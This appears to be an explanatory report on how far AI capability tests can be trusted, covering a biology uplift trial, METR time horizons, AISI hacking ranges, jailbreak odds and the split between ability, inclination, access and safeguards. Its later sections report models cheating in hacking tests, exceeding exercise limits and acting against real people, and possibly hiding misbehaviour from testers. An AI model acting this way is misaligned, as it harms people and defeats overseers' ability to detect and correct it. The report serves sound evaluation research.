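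The main measure was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

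Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. A beginner also can't easily tell when a model is wrong, and the models were often wrong in the task that required analysing DNA sequences. The benchmark scores overstated the help a beginner would get partly because an expert who writes or takes a benchmark already knows what to ask.

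The forecasts that Hong and colleagues collected before the trial show how misleading the earlier evidence had been. Specialists and superforecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI didn't appear.

The trial is strong evidence against a very large benefit to beginners from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about current models. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are well over a year old, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models. The method may matter more than the result, because OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice, and a trial like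 this measures that directly.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most benchmarks need a computer to mark the answers, so they favour tasks with a clear right answer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to other differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and ordinary work. The tasks don't involve other people, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He concludes that the benchmark gives almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many workers or threaten humanity.

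METR's newer tests support part of this criticism. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

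One explanation is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which works well if a computer can check a program or a proof thousands of times a day. It works less well for choosing a research direction, because the results may take a year to arrive and people may disagree about them. METR similarly warned that the index it used to measure Anthropic's speed-up covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

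In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than benchmarks imply. He also writes that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. This evidence is important because it comes from real work. But staff may have given the models harder and vaguer jobs as they improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

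These criticisms weaken some arguments about danger much more than others. Success at hacking is easy to check, because attackers can tell whether they have gained access to a computer. A benchmark of checkable tasks is therefore a reasonable guide to hacking ability, apart from the lack of penalties. Real defenders may notice a failed attempt, but AISI's earlier ranges did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. Running AI research without people, or keeping a takeover plan going for months, depends far more on judgment, so high scores on short programming tasks are weaker evidence of those dangers.

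### When a failed test stops being reassuring

In the worked example, a fail was reassuring because only 5% of dangerous models failed. If 30% failed, a fail would lower the chance of danger only from 10% to

30 / (30 + 360) ≈ 7.7%.

If 40% of the dangerous models failed, the same share as among the harmless ones, the result would not help the tester judge whether a model was dangerous.

A dangerous model can score low on a benchmark for many reasons that have little to do with ability, such as safety filters. On GDPx, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields, the best model scores only 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, partly because its filters held it back in fields such as biology and cybersecurity (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). It comes first if the three fields where filters interfered are left out.

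A small token budget has a similar effect. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on the tasks behind its hacking horizon, to compare them over time. It allows up to 100 million in its network simulations, and expects that models would improve further with more. A model that fails under the lower limit might succeed for an attacker willing to spend more. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

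A model can also fail a test at a step unrelated to the danger being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial systems. AISI warned at the time that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and the later version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model can fail one test and solve part of another, and both results can be accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but it solved 17% of the hard challenges on a test by the security company Irregular that uses real software and hardware (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of them, and neither model solved any in the top difficulty class. The Zero Energy result shows that Sol probably couldn't take over a well-secured network alone, but it doesn't rule out that Sol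 could do serious damage.

Ten attempts may also be too few. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. An attacker who can afford 50 attempts would then succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%,

as long as the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

How much a test result should reassure us also depends on prior evidence. If half of all new models had the dangerous ability, a model that failed the original test would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous, more than the 10% that looked worrying at the start. As models improve, a test also stops being reassuring because nearly every model passes it. AISI reached that point with its short hacking tasks. When it removed the token limit, the models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their horizons.

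A failing result also applies only to the model tested, at the time of the test. Developers can add better tools without retraining the model, and a later version may pass. The two GPT models that solved Zero Energy came out within months of the one that never solved it.

### Ability, inclination, access and safeguards

Even a perfect test of a model's ability doesn't establish that it will cause harm. Harm also requires that the model or a person using it is inclined to cause it, that the model has access to its target and any tools or materials it needs, and that the safeguards fail.

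| Condition | Tests that bear on it | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Cyber ranges, time horizons and the biology trial | Better tools, larger budgets and later versions |
| Inclination | Records of cheating, actions outside a task's limits, monitoring of models at work | Misbehaviour that a model hides, and the intentions of its users |
| Access | Checks on whether a model can leave its test environment, reviews of who can use it | Stolen copies, and models that anyone can download |
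| Safeguards | Attempts to trick a model into helping, ranges with active defenders | Tricks that nobody has tried |

AISI tested the models on Zero Energy without their safeguards, and Hong and colleagues switched off the biology filters. Removing safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but the results don't show what the public could do with the released version. GDPx scores depend on both ability and safeguards, so a low biology score could reflect weak ability or strict safeguards. Tamindir reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best biology score and that the benchmark's makers attribute this to its looser filters.

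Tests of safeguards have their own scores. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra sounds high, but someone who made 20 attempts to trick the model would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%,

if each attempt had the same independent chance. In practice, a company can notice repeated attempts and block the account, so the refusal rate has to be judged together with the monitoring.

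Access can change even when the model doesn't. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), got as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. Once people can run such a model on their own computers, the original developer's monitoring no longer applies to them. In biology, access also includes materials and equipment. Hong and colleagues supplied both, so their trial didn't test whether a beginner could obtain them.

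Inclination is the hardest condition to test, and some of the evidence about it has come from tests of ability. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. It had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work.

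A model's inclination to break rules doesn't seem to increase in step with its ability. In AISI's figures on cheating in hacking tests, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the more capable models, in 7.8%. A score that measures only ability would therefore be a poor guide to which model is more likely to break the rules. METR treats ability and inclination separately in its reports. For example, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days to judge how much it would speed up AI research, and did not try to assess its alignment.

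METR thinks the risk of losing control of current models is limited more by their abilities than by their alignment, but it expects this to change as they improve. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

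A failed test of a model's inclinations is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. Catching a model hiding its actions is strong evidence against it, but a clean record could come from an honest model or from one that conceals its behaviour well. METR says that a test before release can't tell the two apart, because that would require much deeper access to the developer's internal systems.
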